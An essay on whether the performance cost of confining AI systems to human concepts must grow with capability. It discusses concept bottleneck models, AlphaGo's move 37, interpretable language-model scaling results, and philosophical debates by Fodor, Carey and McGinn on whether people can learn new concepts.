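# Fixed or growing human vocabularies, and the cost of keeping AI legible

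## What it costs to keep an AI within human concepts

An AI system is legible to the extent that people can follow how it reaches its outputs. Most current systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers that training adjusts to produce the right outputs. Nobody writes down the rules that such a network ends up using, and *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) points out that networks often solve problems using concepts that are not obvious to people. A developer who wants a legible system can make it reason only with human concepts, but it may then do its job less well. How much less well depends partly on whether human concepts include only those people have today or also those they could learn.

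### Concepts and words

A concept is a reusable unit of knowledge that helps a person or program classify, predict or act in new cases. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) give the example of a beak: a person or program that understands what a beak is can use it to identify birds. They add that a concept should be minimal, with irrelevant information removed. A memorised photograph of one heron meets neither condition, because it is little help in identifying other birds and includes irrelevant details such as the pond.

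A concept vocabulary is the set of concepts that a person, a community or a machine can use. The term is slightly misleading, because the set can include concepts that have no word. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) ask the reader to imagine doing without the word "house". Speakers would still know what a house was, but they would have to describe one every time and could no longer build compounds like "houseboat". People can also know a word without having the concept. In a talk called *Alignment and Interpretability*, Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives the example of the Korean word *Jeong*, an affection that develops only over time. A foreign listener can repeat the word at once, but would need to learn a good deal about Korean culture to understand it. Naming something a machine does is therefore different from understanding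 it, and the number of words in a dictionary would be a poor measure of the concepts a community can use.

### A network that must go through named features

The simplest way to restrict a network to human concepts is a concept bottleneck model. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) gave the design its name. Researchers had built similar systems to recognise faces and animals a decade earlier, but dropped them when ordinary neural networks proved more accurate.

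Their main example is grading knee X-rays for osteoarthritis. To grade a knee, a radiologist looks for signs such as a narrowed space between the bones, bone spurs and calcification. Koh and colleagues divide their network into similar steps. The first part estimates ten such signs from the X-ray, each on a radiologist's scale. The second part receives only those ten numbers and uses them to grade severity, so anything in the image that the numbers leave out cannot affect the grade directly. In return, a radiologist can read the numbers, overwrite one that looks wrong, and see the grade change.

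### The size of the loss

The legibility cost of a constraint like this is the amount by which it lowers the best performance an AI can reach. Suppose a program must sort 100 photographs into two equally common species of bird. In 70 of them, features that birdwatchers already name are enough to identify the species. In the other 30, the only reliable difference is the spacing of some fine bars under the wing, which no birdwatcher has ever noticed. An unconstrained network that has learned to use the bars gets all 100 right. A network confined to the named features gets the 70 right and about half of the other 30 by guessing, for a total of about 85, so the legibility cost is about 15 percentage points.

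By definition, the cost can't be negative, because an unconstrained system is free to use the ten signs too, so its best cannot be worse. The measured cost was negative on the knee X-rays, where grades run from 0 to 3. The ordinary network had a typical error (root mean square) of 0.441, and the better bottleneck versions had 0.418. This is possible because Koh and colleagues compared two trained networks, not the two best possible ones. The bottleneck network also had an advantage, since its training data included radiologists' readings of the signs. With about a quarter of the data, it did as well as the ordinary network did with all of it.

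A simplified calculation in the same paper shows roughly when such help matters. Suppose an input has *d* dimensions, *k* concepts capture everything relevant in it, and all the relations are linear. Let *a* be the variance of the noise in the answers and *b* the variance of the noise in the concept labels. With plenty of training data, the bottleneck model's avoidable error is then at most ((*k*/*d*)·*a* + *b*) / (*a* + *b*) times that of the ordinary model. For 10 concepts, 1,000 dimensions, *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.1, that comes to one tenth. A short list of concepts therefore makes learning easier when the labels have little noise and the concepts capture everything relevant. The knee task met the second condition unusually well, since radiologists use those very signs to assign the grade.

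Koh and colleagues also tested a harder task, identifying 200 bird species in photographs, with 112 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape as the concepts. The ordinary network misclassified 17.5% of photographs. The two strict bottleneck versions misclassified 24.0% and 24.3%, between six and seven percentage points more. A looser version, in which training could adjust the concepts slightly to improve the final answer, misclassified 19.9%.

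More recent work suggests that much of such a gap can come from a badly chosen list of concepts. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports results on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. An unconstrained network was right 76.15% of the time. When about five concepts had to account for nearly all of each decision, accuracy fell to 62.20% with concepts that a language model had listed in advance, but only to 72.18% with concepts extracted from the unconstrained network itself. To extract them, a second network re-expressed the first one's activity as a long list of features, few of them active at once, and a language model named each feature after looking at example images. The loss in accuracy was therefore about 4 points instead of 14, though the methods also label images differently, so the source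 of the list may not explain the whole difference. The extracted concepts include some that people already had, such as the indicator lights and control knobs the network uses to tell modems from radios, which suggests that the earlier list was poorly suited to the task.

Measurements can also understate how much accuracy a model loses when it is restricted to human concepts. In several recent designs, both parts of the model are linear, and two linear steps in a row amount to one, so the bottleneck constrains nothing. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) gave such models random strings of letters or terms from Roman law as "concepts" and still got more than 85% accuracy on a 100-category version of ImageNet. A small loss of accuracy is therefore meaningful only if replacing the concepts with nonsense would have made the loss larger. De Santis and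 colleagues limit the number of concepts per decision partly for this reason, but they concede that random words still score above chance in their set-up.

### What only the machine has

In a 2022 keynote at a machine-learning conference, summarised in AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022), Kim drew two overlapping regions, H for what humans represent and M for what machines represent. The legibility cost depends most on M minus H, the concepts that a machine uses and no person has, such as the fine wing bars in the invented example. Excluding one of these concepts hurts performance only if the concept helps with the task. A bottleneck model usually gives up more than M minus H, because its designers pick only a few dozen or a few hundred concepts from H.

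The overlapping circles are a simplification. Hewitt and colleagues, who reproduce the drawing, expect that even the concepts in the overlap would differ between humans and machines on close inspection. For example, what a machine tracks when it seems to track "sentiment" in a text probably differs systematically from the human concept.

Kim's illustration of M minus H, and nearly everyone's since, is a move in the board game Go. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a match in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Its 37th move in the second game put a stone where professionals would not have put one. Google, DeepMind's owner, estimated the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. A viewer commenting on *What was so great about Move 37*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says the expert commentator on the live broadcast placed the stone on the demonstration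 board and then moved it, assuming the move had been entered wrongly. In the anniversary essay *From games to biology and beyond*, DeepMind's head, Hassabis (2026), calls the move decisive because about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it.

That last claim looks too strong. The main developer of KataGo, one of the stronger later Go programs, writes in the same discussion that KataGo's estimate of who was winning hardly changes across the move, and that other moves were about as good. The move's rarity doesn't prove much either, since Google gave the same odds of 1 in 10,000 to move 78 in the fourth game, which Lee himself played. The usual story does seem right that AlphaGo could sense which positions would prove valuable much later, and that professionals at the time couldn't do this for positions of this kind. The KataGo developer describes the programs'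 advantage as largely an accumulation of such judgements, many of them only very slightly better than what a professional would choose. A rule against playing move 37 would therefore have hardly affected AlphaGo's chances, but a rule against using the judgement behind it could have weakened the program considerably over a whole game.

The developer also doubts that anyone could usefully explain the move in words, but thinks professionals today may have a different feel for such positions after practising with the programs. If so, part of M minus H has been moving into H without anyone naming it.

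### Why anyone would pay

One reason to accept a legibility cost is that people can check the result. *Knee-xRAI* (2026) describes a system for the same knee-grading task that reports the features behind each grade, and argues that this lets a clinician without specialist training trust or challenge the grade. When the developers withheld the evidence on joint space to see how much the system relied on it, the share of the most severe knees it recognised fell from 88% to zero. A clinician would hope to find this reliance, because loss of joint space defines the higher grades.

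People can also correct a system whose intermediate steps they understand. In a simulation with perfect corrections, Koh and colleagues supplied the true values of two of the ten signs, and the error on the knee X-rays fell from above 0.4 to about 0.3. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on 705 people and found a smaller, less consistent benefit. Participants who had to tell two species of sparrow apart were right 73% of the time unaided, 79% when they saw the model's answer, and 83% when they could also see and edit its concepts. The difference between the last two figures was not statistically significant. About a third of those who could edit never did. Excluding them raises the 83% to 86%, which is significantly better than seeing the answer alone, but the people who edited may also have been more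 careful. In a parallel task with fraudulent emails, where the concepts were vaguer (such as "time pressure"), editing did not improve accuracy over seeing the answer alone.

The remaining reason is to learn from the machine. The abstract of Kim's ICLR lecture, *Beyond interpretability*, describes the ultimate goal as a language that will let people learn from AI and be inspired by it. A bottleneck model whose concepts people listed beforehand serves this purpose badly, because it can show them which of those concepts matter most but can't add new ones.

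### Known now, or teachable

"The AI must use human concepts" can therefore mean either that the AI may use only concepts people have now, or that it may use any concept people could be taught, provided someone teaches it to them. In the invented example, the present-day rule lowers accuracy by 15 points. But if birdwatchers learn to see the wing bars, the bars become another named feature, and a network confined to named features gets all 100 photographs right, with no change to the machine. Since the concepts people could be taught include those they already have, the teachable rule can never reduce performance more than the present-day rule does, and it reduces performance less whenever people could learn a useful concept in M minus H.

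It is unclear whether people can learn many such concepts. Schut and colleagues, who worked with chess grandmasters and the program AlphaZero, tested novelty and teachability separately because a concept can be new to people and still be beyond them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer the optimistic conjecture that humans can understand anything a network has learned that carries over to new cases. If they are right, the teachable rule doesn't reduce performance in the long run, though it may reduce it a good deal while the teaching goes on. Hewitt and colleagues doubt that people will ever be able to reason about some machine peculiarities, such as meaningless one-word changes to a request that drastically alter a system's response. Most of these peculiarities are faults, however, so a system could lose them without performing worse.

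People often argue that the cost of keeping AI legible must grow as AI becomes more capable. Does that argument hold only if human vocabulary is fixed, and how much of it still holds if people can learn the concepts that machines discover?

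## The argument that the cost must grow

Human concepts can look like a narrow channel through which an AI's reasoning must pass if people are to follow it. The more capable the AI, the more of its reasoning will fail to fit. This is the bottleneck argument, and in this short form it leaves several steps unstated. In full, with H again standing for the concepts people have, it runs:

1. On some tasks, the best performance uses concepts outside H.
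2. No human concepts can replace these concepts without loss.
3. These concepts become more numerous or more important as AI becomes more capable.
4. H does not grow, or grows too slowly to keep up.

So the legibility cost grows as AI becomes more capable.

AlphaGo's ability to predict which stones would matter much later in a game makes premise 1 plausible, at least for Go in 2016. Premise 2 is harder to judge, because people can often describe a new concept in old terms. Birdwatchers who have never noticed the bars under a wing still have the concepts of a bar, a wing and a gap, so someone could describe the missing feature to them. The description replaces the machine's concept only if it picks out the same birds and is short enough to use before the bird flies away.

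The conclusion follows only if the combined contribution of the excluded concepts grows. Premise 3 mentions both their number and their importance, but growth in number alone isn't enough. A Go program might acquire a thousand new judgements that together barely improve its play, and a rule against using them would then barely weaken it.

### Why the argument needs a fixed or slow vocabulary

The first three premises are not enough by themselves to show that the cost must grow, because people may learn the concepts they now lack. If an AI relies more and more on such concepts, the cost of a rule against using them should grow as long as people go on lacking them.

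Suppose a program identifies birds from photographs, with so many possible species that guessing rarely helps. At the start, the features birdwatchers know are enough to identify the bird in 50 of every 100 photographs. Each year, a new version of the program finds one feature that nobody had noticed and that no older feature can replace, which lets it identify the bird in another 10. Birdwatchers take a year to learn each new feature.

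| Year | Correct using any feature | Correct using features people had at the start | Correct using features people have that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 70 | 50 | 60 |
| 3 | 80 | 50 | 70 |

The first three premises hold because the best program depends on more and more features from outside the starting vocabulary, none of which has a substitute. A program confined to the starting vocabulary falls behind the best program by 10 photographs, then 20, then 30, while one confined to whatever birdwatchers know that year is always 10 behind. The best program becomes more capable every year, but the loss from keeping it legible stays the same.

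A defender could reply that premise 3 is about the concepts people lack at any given time, not those they lacked at the start. On this reading, premise 3 is false in the example, where people lack exactly one useful feature each year. It can be true only if machines discover useful concepts faster than people learn them, which premise 4 was supposed to add.

### Alien concepts

Not all writers who expect AI to become less legible assume that human vocabulary is fixed. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) reports the expectations of Chris Olah, who then led an OpenAI team that studied the insides of neural networks. Hubinger wrote the post after long exchanges with Olah, but warns that it is a personal interpretation.

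Olah describes a curve of how interpretable models are as they become stronger. Very simple models, such as a straight line fitted to data, are easy to understand. Somewhat stronger ones are confusing. Olah theorises that they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need, so they use muddled versions. Still stronger models have clearer concepts. For example, Olah found InceptionV1, a network that recognises images, easier to interpret than the weaker AlexNet. The curve climbs until about human level, where Olah expects it to turn down as models develop "still crisp but now quite alien concepts".

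If the downturn is real, it supports premise 3 for systems above human level, but it leaves open whether people could learn the alien concepts. Each new abstraction might be learnable and extremely useful to anyone who mastered it, but take more effort to master than the one before. The curve would fall in that case too.

Hubinger doubts that the downturn is inevitable, calling it "just an artifact of using a human overseer". With an "amplified" overseer, roughly a person working with AI assistance, Hubinger thinks interpretability could keep rising or at least level off. This would preserve legibility only if the assistants explain the alien concepts until the person can use them, which means H has grown. If only the assistants can follow the reasoning and the person simply trusts their verdict, people understand no more of it than before.

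Ayonrinde and Jaburi use "alien concepts" more narrowly, for machine concepts that people could never understand. They accept that other unfamiliar concepts may become understandable with effort, translation or a good explanation. Their optimistic conjecture is in effect that neural networks have few or no alien concepts vital to how they behave. A weaker form is that people can understand most of what matters. They don't argue for either form and leave proof or refutation to later work.

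Even the stronger form doesn't defeat the bottleneck argument, because it assumes people have enough time, as well as memory devices and other tools. People might be able to understand every machine concept eventually and still fall further behind each year.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition of an alien concept also conflates being incomprehensible to people with being effectively untranslatable into human terms. People can learn some concepts without any translation. Children, for example, learn what red looks like from examples, though no description could teach them. People might likewise learn a machine concept by practice even if nobody can put it into existing words, so a failed explanation is weak evidence that they can't learn it.

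### A result for a fixed observer

*On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (Li, 2026) explicitly assumes a fixed observer. It argues that as a system's predictions approach the best accuracy possible, "interpretability for a fixed observer must strictly decrease".

The reasoning starts from Landauer's principle, a result in physics according to which erasing one bit of information releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* the temperature. A mind that runs on limited power *P* can therefore process only a limited number of bits in a time *t*:

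*B* ≈ *Pt* / (*kT* ln 2)

Li treats *B* as a cap on the complexity of a single step of thought, measured by the length of the shortest program that describes the step. To understand a machine's decision, a person must break it into steps that each fit under the human cap. If no such breakdown exists, people can check that the decision worked but can never know why it worked. Li's main example is AlphaGo's move 37.

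The cap is far too loose to explain any of this. Li associates the human mind with a power of about 20 watts, for which the formula gives roughly 7 × 10²¹ bits per second at body temperature. A network with a trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, contains 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, so a person limited only by this cap could take in the entire network about 400 million times a second. People's real limits are much tighter and come from memory, attention and time, which are not in the formula.

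The claimed strict decrease doesn't follow from a cap either, and Li doesn't prove it. A cap would put only some decisions out of reach. A more accurate theory is sometimes even simpler. Kepler's ellipses predicted the planets' positions better than the older systems of circles moving on circles, and they were easier to describe.

Li's observer has a fixed capacity, which is different from a fixed vocabulary, and this difference matters most for the bottleneck argument. Someone whose capacity never changes can still learn a concept and then handle in one step what used to take many. Li's example of how meaning arises is a small child who connects a repeated sound with the sight of water and the relief of thirst. Li also holds that limited minds can represent structures of any complexity by combining simpler parts. So even if the result for a fixed observer is right, it supports premise 4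 only for decisions that no amount of learning could make manageable.

### Do better models come to share our concepts?

The rising part of Olah's curve suggests an objection to premise 3. If stronger models have clearer and more recognisable concepts, then concepts outside H should matter less as AI improves, and the legibility cost should shrink.

It is reasonable to expect this convergence because people and networks predict the same world. A network too small to represent dogs properly may have to rely on a mixture of fur textures and ear shapes that no person would pick out. With more capacity, it can learn the concept of a dog, which people also found useful.

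But this is a reason to expect agreement only where the human concept is the best one available. Where people's concepts are rough approximations, a network that keeps improving will first move towards them and then away from them, each time because a better concept is available. The gap can therefore narrow while machines catch up with people and widen again once machines overtake them. Since this happens at different times in different fields, the gap could be narrowing in one field while it widens in another.

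Hubinger can cite Olah's experience with actual networks, such as the two that recognise images, as evidence for the rise in the curve. The fall is a hypothesis, and Hubinger gives no measurements to support it.

### Measuring the cost as models grow

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of building human-readable concepts into a language model and reported "a small, fixed scaling offset rather than a growing penalty".

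A language model turns its input text into a long list of numbers, called its internal state, and uses that state to predict words. The team at Guide Labs inserted a module that rewrites the state as a sum of three parts. The first is made up of 33,732 labelled concepts, each with a name and a description. The second is made up of 101,196 unlabelled concepts, whose content the model learns during training. The third is a remainder containing whatever the concepts don't capture.

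A language model, rather than people, wrote most of the labels. It first tagged 44 million short passages from 6.6 million documents. Software then grouped similar tags, and the language model scored the groups for coherence, named those that passed and helped merge near-duplicates. That produced about 33,600 concepts, and the team added about 126 categories, mostly for tone and for references to demographic groups. A smaller program marked which concepts occurred in each passage of the training text. During training, the new model was penalized whenever its estimates differed from those marks.

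The labels still come largely from things people wrote, and people recognise many of them. The team showed nine annotators the words most characteristic of 100 of the concepts, without the concepts' names. In 55% of responses, the annotators judged that the words formed a recognisable concept, and in 17% that they were incoherent. For 34 of the concepts, annotators also rated how well names fitted, without knowing who had written them. The language model's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names written by other annotators averaged 3.50. The labelled concepts are therefore a fair but noisy sample of H.

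The team trained models of nine sizes, with 10, 25, 85, 200, 400 and 800 million parameters and with 1.5, 3 and 5 billion. They compared versions with and without the module, both for models that predict the next word and for diffusion models, which fill in blanked-out words. Their measure was loss, a penalty for giving the correct word a low probability. Madsen and colleagues plot the loss of each run and fit curves to the results. Converted into percentages, the curves give:

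| Model | Fall in loss for each tenfold increase in compute | Estimated loss with unlimited compute |
|---|---|---|
| Next-word, ordinary | 12.9% | 1.86 |
| Next-word, with concepts | 14.9% | 1.19 |
| Diffusion, ordinary | 11.5% | 2.66 |
| Diffusion, with concepts | 15.3% | 1.94 |

The loss falls faster with the module in both designs, so on these figures the cost of the module shrinks. Taken literally, the last column implies that models with the module end up better than ordinary ones, which can't be a real benefit because a true legibility cost is never negative. Madsen and colleagues point to a likely cause of the distortion. The list of concepts is the same length at every size, so the module makes up about 89% of the smallest model's parameters but only about 5% of the 5-billion-parameter model's. This burdens the small models heavily and exaggerates how much they gain by growing.

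The comparison also spans a narrower range of compute than the three orders of magnitude mentioned in the abstract. The budgets for the two versions overlap only between about 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ operations, a factor of ten.

The one model well beyond that range, Steerling-8B, has 8 billion parameters and includes the module. Its loss was 2.72, against a prediction of 2.61 based on the smaller models with concepts. Such models evidently improve fairly predictably, but there is no matching model without the module, trained on the same text, to show how much the module worsens performance. On seven standard tests, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6%, while six other open models of similar size averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%. Their developers used 2 to 16 times as much compute and different data, so this comparison can't isolate the module's effect either.

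A more basic difficulty is that the module removes almost no information from the model's state. The remainder holds everything the concepts miss, so the three parts add up to exactly the original state when the model is in use. Training discourages the model from relying on the remainder by randomly blanking some of it out, but the experiment still mainly measures what a model loses when it has to sort its reasoning into concepts, not what it would lose if it were confined to human ones.

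In one trial, with a model of about 1.5 billion parameters, the team removed the remainder, so everything had to pass through the labelled and unlabelled concepts. The loss stayed clearly higher throughout. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible of four endings to a passage, the score levelled off at about 31% instead of 36%, and guessing gets 25%. This gives premise 2 some support, since nearly 135,000 concepts together couldn't replace what the remainder carried. But compression may have caused part of the damage. The team compressed the unlabelled concepts to save memory, and another trial showed that this makes a model rely more on the remainder.

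The trial used only one size of model, so it can't show whether this larger cost grows with model size. Madsen and colleagues kept the remainder partly because of "uncertainty over how that cost would compound at larger scale", and premise 3 is about how it compounds. None of their seven design comparisons confined a model to the labelled concepts.

They also report signs of convergence. A language model rated how well the words that each labelled concept makes more likely match the concept's name. The ratings rose with compute, reaching 3.77 out of 5 for Steerling-8B, and the rise depended more on the amount of training text than on model size. Training doesn't reward this match directly, but it does supply the labels. The rise therefore shows models getting better at using a human vocabulary they were given, but not whether they would have developed it without the labels. The share of each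 prediction that comes from concepts rather than the remainder also rose, and was about 88% in Steerling-8B. But this share includes unlabelled concepts, so it would also rise if a model relied more on concepts that nobody has named.

All these models learned mainly by predicting text. Most of that text expresses what people already think, so human concepts are unusually well suited to the task, and premise 3 is less likely to hold for text prediction than for other tasks. In reinforcement learning, a system finds out by trial and error which actions earn a reward, so a concept that helps it win games is useful whether or not any person would recognise it. AlphaGo learned partly in this way, but Steerling-8B did not, since it only imitated example conversations in its last stage of training.

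The study also does not reach a field in which AI exceeds people. Before that last stage, Steerling-8B solved 44% of a standard set of grade-school mathematics problems, which puts it well before the downturn on Olah's curve. Those who expect lasting convergence and those who expect the gap to widen again above human level would both predict no growing cost at that point. To find out who is right, someone would have to train a series of increasingly strong programs for a game such as Go, continuing well past the best human players, and confine a copy of each to labelled concepts with no remainder. If the confined copies fell further behind the originals while the list of concepts stayed the same, that would directly support premise 3. Testing premise 4 would require a second series, in which the list expanded to include whatever players had learned from the programs in the meantime.

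## Three ways a human vocabulary could be fixed

Premise 4 of the bottleneck argument says that H, the stock of concepts people have, does not grow, or grows too slowly to keep up with machines. People might believe this because they think that a language has a fixed list of words, that human minds can form only a fixed range of thoughts, or that a person can keep only a few ideas in mind at once. The first claim is plainly false, the second has long been disputed, and the third is roughly true. But none of them is the same as premise 4, which is about the concepts people can actually use.

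### The list of words

Languages gain and lose words all the time. Rule and Piantadosi (2025), in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, mention "blockchain" as a recent word and "phlogiston", the substance chemists once thought burning released, as one that has faded. They also teach the reader the word "fierljeppen", which names a Dutch sport in which contestants jump onto a pole standing in a canal, climb it as it tips over, and try to land as far away as possible on the other side. A one-sentence description is enough to give most readers at least a rudimentary concept of the sport.

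A better version of the claim is that human vocabulary doesn't need to grow, because people can describe whatever a machine discovers in words they already have. Hewitt and colleagues consider this objection to their proposal that people coin new words for machine concepts. People often extend their knowledge by combining familiar words into longer descriptions, and it is hard to see how anyone could understand something they couldn't describe. On this view, researchers need a good way to translate machine concepts into ordinary language.

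Hewitt and colleagues concede that it may be possible to describe any concept in existing words. But they argue that the description may be long, and that long descriptions are hard to combine, like the one speakers would need if they didn't have the word "house". Chess players, for example, discuss each other's games in terms of forks (one piece attacking two at once) and pins (a piece that can't safely move because it shields a more valuable one). Without these terms, they would spend most of the conversation describing the board.

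This reply is a better case for new concepts than for new words. A player who has seen hundreds of forks will spot one at a glance, even without knowing the term. The word helps mainly when players discuss the game or a teacher points out the pattern to a pupil. Some new words wouldn't help at all. Hewitt and colleagues note that a word for the exact placement of the chairs around one table would be too precise for anyone to use twice. They also borrow psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that teaching works best on what a learner cannot yet do alone but can do with help. If a machine concept lies far beyond that range, people could learn a word for it without understanding the concept.

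### Ten layers of three

A simple calculation shows how much building blocks can help. Suppose everyone shares a set of basic terms, with ten layers of concepts above them, and each concept is defined by combining three items from the layer directly below. A concept in the bottom layer then stands for 3 basic terms, one in the next layer for 9, and one in the top layer for 3¹⁰ = 59,049. Someone who knew only the basic terms could be given the top concept as one long description, but reading it would take almost four hours at 250 words a minute, and nobody would remember the beginning by the time they finished. Someone who learns the layers in order never has to combine more than three things at a time.

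The total amount to learn depends on how often concepts recur. If every part is different, there are 29,524 definitions to learn, containing 88,572 terms in total. That is about 50% longer than the single description, so the layers make the material manageable but not shorter. If instead each layer below the top contains only three concepts, which the layer above combines in different ways, there are only 28 definitions to learn, three in each of nine layers and one at the top. Much of mathematics is like this, with a few concepts such as number and function appearing in the definitions of thousands of others.

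The 59,049 terms pick out exactly the same things as the top concept, but they are far too many to use when making a decision. So premise 2, that no human concepts can replace the machine's without loss, is true in practice for a person who hasn't learned the layers. Once the person has learned them, the top concept belongs to H, and the premise no longer applies to it.

### Fodor's argument that nobody learns a basic concept

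A limit on what people can think would be more serious than a shortage of words. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued from 1975 onwards that people cannot learn any truly new basic concept, meaning one that they can't define in terms of others. Rule and Piantadosi reconstruct several versions of the argument. Its core runs:

1. To learn a concept, a person has to form hypotheses about what it means and test them against experience.
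2. A person can form hypotheses only out of concepts they already have.
3. No combination of other concepts expresses a basic concept.
4. So the only hypothesis that could express a new basic concept is one that already contains it.

So nobody can learn a new basic concept.

In a typical experiment on concept learning, people see shapes of various sizes and colours and have to work out what makes some of them "daxes". Suppose a dax is anything small or red. On Fodor's view, the participants haven't acquired a concept, because they could already think "small or red". They have only learned which of their existing concepts the word expresses.

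So far this leaves much room for learning. No program written in Python can increase what Python is able to express, but programmers still write new and useful programs in it. Fodor's conclusion became radical when he added that nearly all concepts with a word of their own are basic, because attempts to define such words in simpler terms have nearly always failed. If so, people would be born with a latent concept of a carburettor, which experience merely triggers. In 1981 Fodor wrote of this conclusion, "I am not convinced myself." But by 2008 he held that people can't learn even a compound concept such as "green or triangular", since they would already need the concept to state the hypothesis they would test in learning it.

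Fodor's argument that everyone's basic concepts are fixed at birth doesn't support the bottleneck argument, because his fixed stock is enormous. It includes the concepts behind almost every word in every language, and behind inventions that nobody has made yet. If a machine's concept is in the stock, the right experience can trigger it, and people can then use a concept they couldn't use before. H has then grown, even if Fodor would refuse to call this learning. Supporting premise 4 would take machine concepts that are missing from the stock and that people can't build out of it, and Fodor's argument gives no reason to expect any.

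The argument is also open to doubt. Deigan's *Don't Trust Fodor's Guide in Monte Carlo* (2021) defends the possibility of learning concepts by testing hypotheses. As Rule and Piantadosi explain the idea, many computer models of learning generate their hypotheses at random. Such a learner may generate a hypothesis once and not again for a very long time. Until the learner finds and labels it, they can't reliably think it, so it is odd to insist that they had the concept all along.

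### Having a concept by degrees

Rule and Piantadosi go further and treat having a concept as a matter of degree. Let *T*(*c*) be the number of bits of information needed to specify a concept *c*, and *R*(*c*) the number that a learner must still get from outside in order to represent it. Then:

degree of possession of *c* = *T*(*c*) − *R*(*c*)

They illustrate this with word processors and the text of *The Hobbit*, which they estimate to contain about 587,000 bits. An ordinary word processor can display the book only if someone types it in, so nearly all the information has to come from the typist. Now add 19 unlabelled buttons, each of which inserts one chapter. The typist has to supply only the right order, which takes log₂(19!), or about 57 bits. With a button for each of the book's 4,850 or so sentences instead, the typist has to supply about 52,400 bits. (Rule and Piantadosi give 36,316,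 apparently because they took a natural logarithm here instead of one to base 2.)

All three programs can produce the same texts, since anyone can type anything on the keyboard. The buttons only make one text far easier to produce. Human learning may be similar. Perhaps, as Fodor held, learning never makes an impossible thought possible, but it can still make a hopelessly difficult thought easy to reach. This is the kind of growth that matters to the bottleneck argument, which is about what people can follow in practice.

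### How children come to understand "seven"

Susan Carey, a psychologist at Harvard, thinks that people do learn new basic concepts, such as number. In *Précis of The Origin of Concepts*, Carey (2011) writes that infants start out able to keep track of individual objects, but only up to three or four. They can also judge roughly how many things a large group contains, but not precisely enough to tell 10 from 11. Children learning to talk can also pick up the difference between singular and plural. None of these abilities is enough to represent exactly seven.

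Shortly after their second birthday, middle-class American children can recite the first few number words while pointing to objects, but the words mean no more to them than "a, b, c". They first work out what "one" means, and take every other number word to mean something like "some". Seven to nine months later they work out "two", and after that "three" and then "four". They can then notice that each step along the memorised list goes with adding one more object to a set. They infer that this holds for the rest of the list, and from then on they know what "seven" means. The whole process takes a year and a half to two years from when they begin to recite.

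Carey's evidence that children undergo a real change, rather than getting gradually better at counting, is that their answers are consistent across tasks. A child who understands only "one" and "two" when asked to hand over a number of objects shows the same limit on other tasks, such as saying how many there will be after someone adds one. Children who get past the limit on one task get past it on all of them.

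The crucial step in Carey's account is that the child learns a set of symbols, and how they relate to one another, before knowing what they stand for. The child fills in these placeholders later by comparing them with something already understood. Carey finds the same process in the history of science. Kepler coined the term *vis motrix*, an ancestor of Newton's concept of gravity, for whatever in the sun moved the planets, then spent years working out its properties by analogy with light and magnetism.

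According to Rule and Piantadosi, the philosopher Georges Rey objects that children must have been able to express the number concepts from the start, so bootstrapping lets them use an ability they already had. In *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought*, Carey (2014) holds that learning can create concepts that can't be defined by combining earlier ones. Carey also thinks Rey's sense of "having" a concept is empty, because nobody denies that newborns have the potential to acquire whatever concepts adults have.

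Both sides can agree that a two-year-old can't use the concept of seven but can a couple of years later, which is enough for the bottleneck argument. Carey's account also suggests that new words could be more useful as placeholders than as abbreviations. If people can learn a word before its meaning, they could start with a word for a machine concept and then work out what it refers to. They would need something to compare it with, as the child has small sets of objects, and for some machine concepts there may be nothing suitable.

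Carey's other examples are less encouraging, because they show that people can be slow to acquire even old, well-understood concepts. To understand fractions, a pupil has to give up the idea that every number has a next one. According to Carey, half of the college-bound students who take the SAT, an American entrance exam, don't understand fractions and decimals. Many children are also sure that a small piece of Styrofoam weighs nothing, because they don't distinguish weight from density. One course addresses this by asking pupils who think a grain of rice weighs nothing how 50 grains can weigh something. Rule and Piantadosi suggest that existing ideas can make a concept take more information to learn than to state, and that relativity may be an example.

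### Minds that are closed to some truths

Humans might be unable to form some concepts at all. The indigo bunting, a small migratory bird, learns from the night sky which way is north, but no amount of experience would enable the mechanism in its brain that does this to learn what a carburettor is. The philosopher Colin McGinn thinks that human minds have similar limits. In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), he calls a type of mind cognitively closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot lead it to understand that property or theory. Monkeys can understand things that rats can't, people can understand things that monkeys can't, and McGinn sees no reason why other minds couldn't understand things that people can't.

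McGinn's own example is the link between the brain and consciousness. McGinn argues that some natural property of the brain must explain the link, but that people can't form a concept of that property, either by introspection or by studying the brain. McGinn admits that centuries of failure are suggestive but hardly conclusive. McGinn also compares us to five-year-old children trying to understand relativity, which is an awkward illustration of a fixed limit because some of those children later learn relativity.

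Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, argue that McGinn confuses finding a theory with finding it intuitive. According to quantum mechanics, a particle can in a certain sense be in two places at once. Perhaps nobody will ever find that intuitive, but physicists can state the theory and use it to make accurate predictions. Vlerick and Boudry think the true theory of consciousness might be like this, and that McGinn's arguments show at most that we would never feel we had grasped it. They also note that intuitions can change. The idea that the earth moves once seemed as absurd as anything in quantum mechanics does now.

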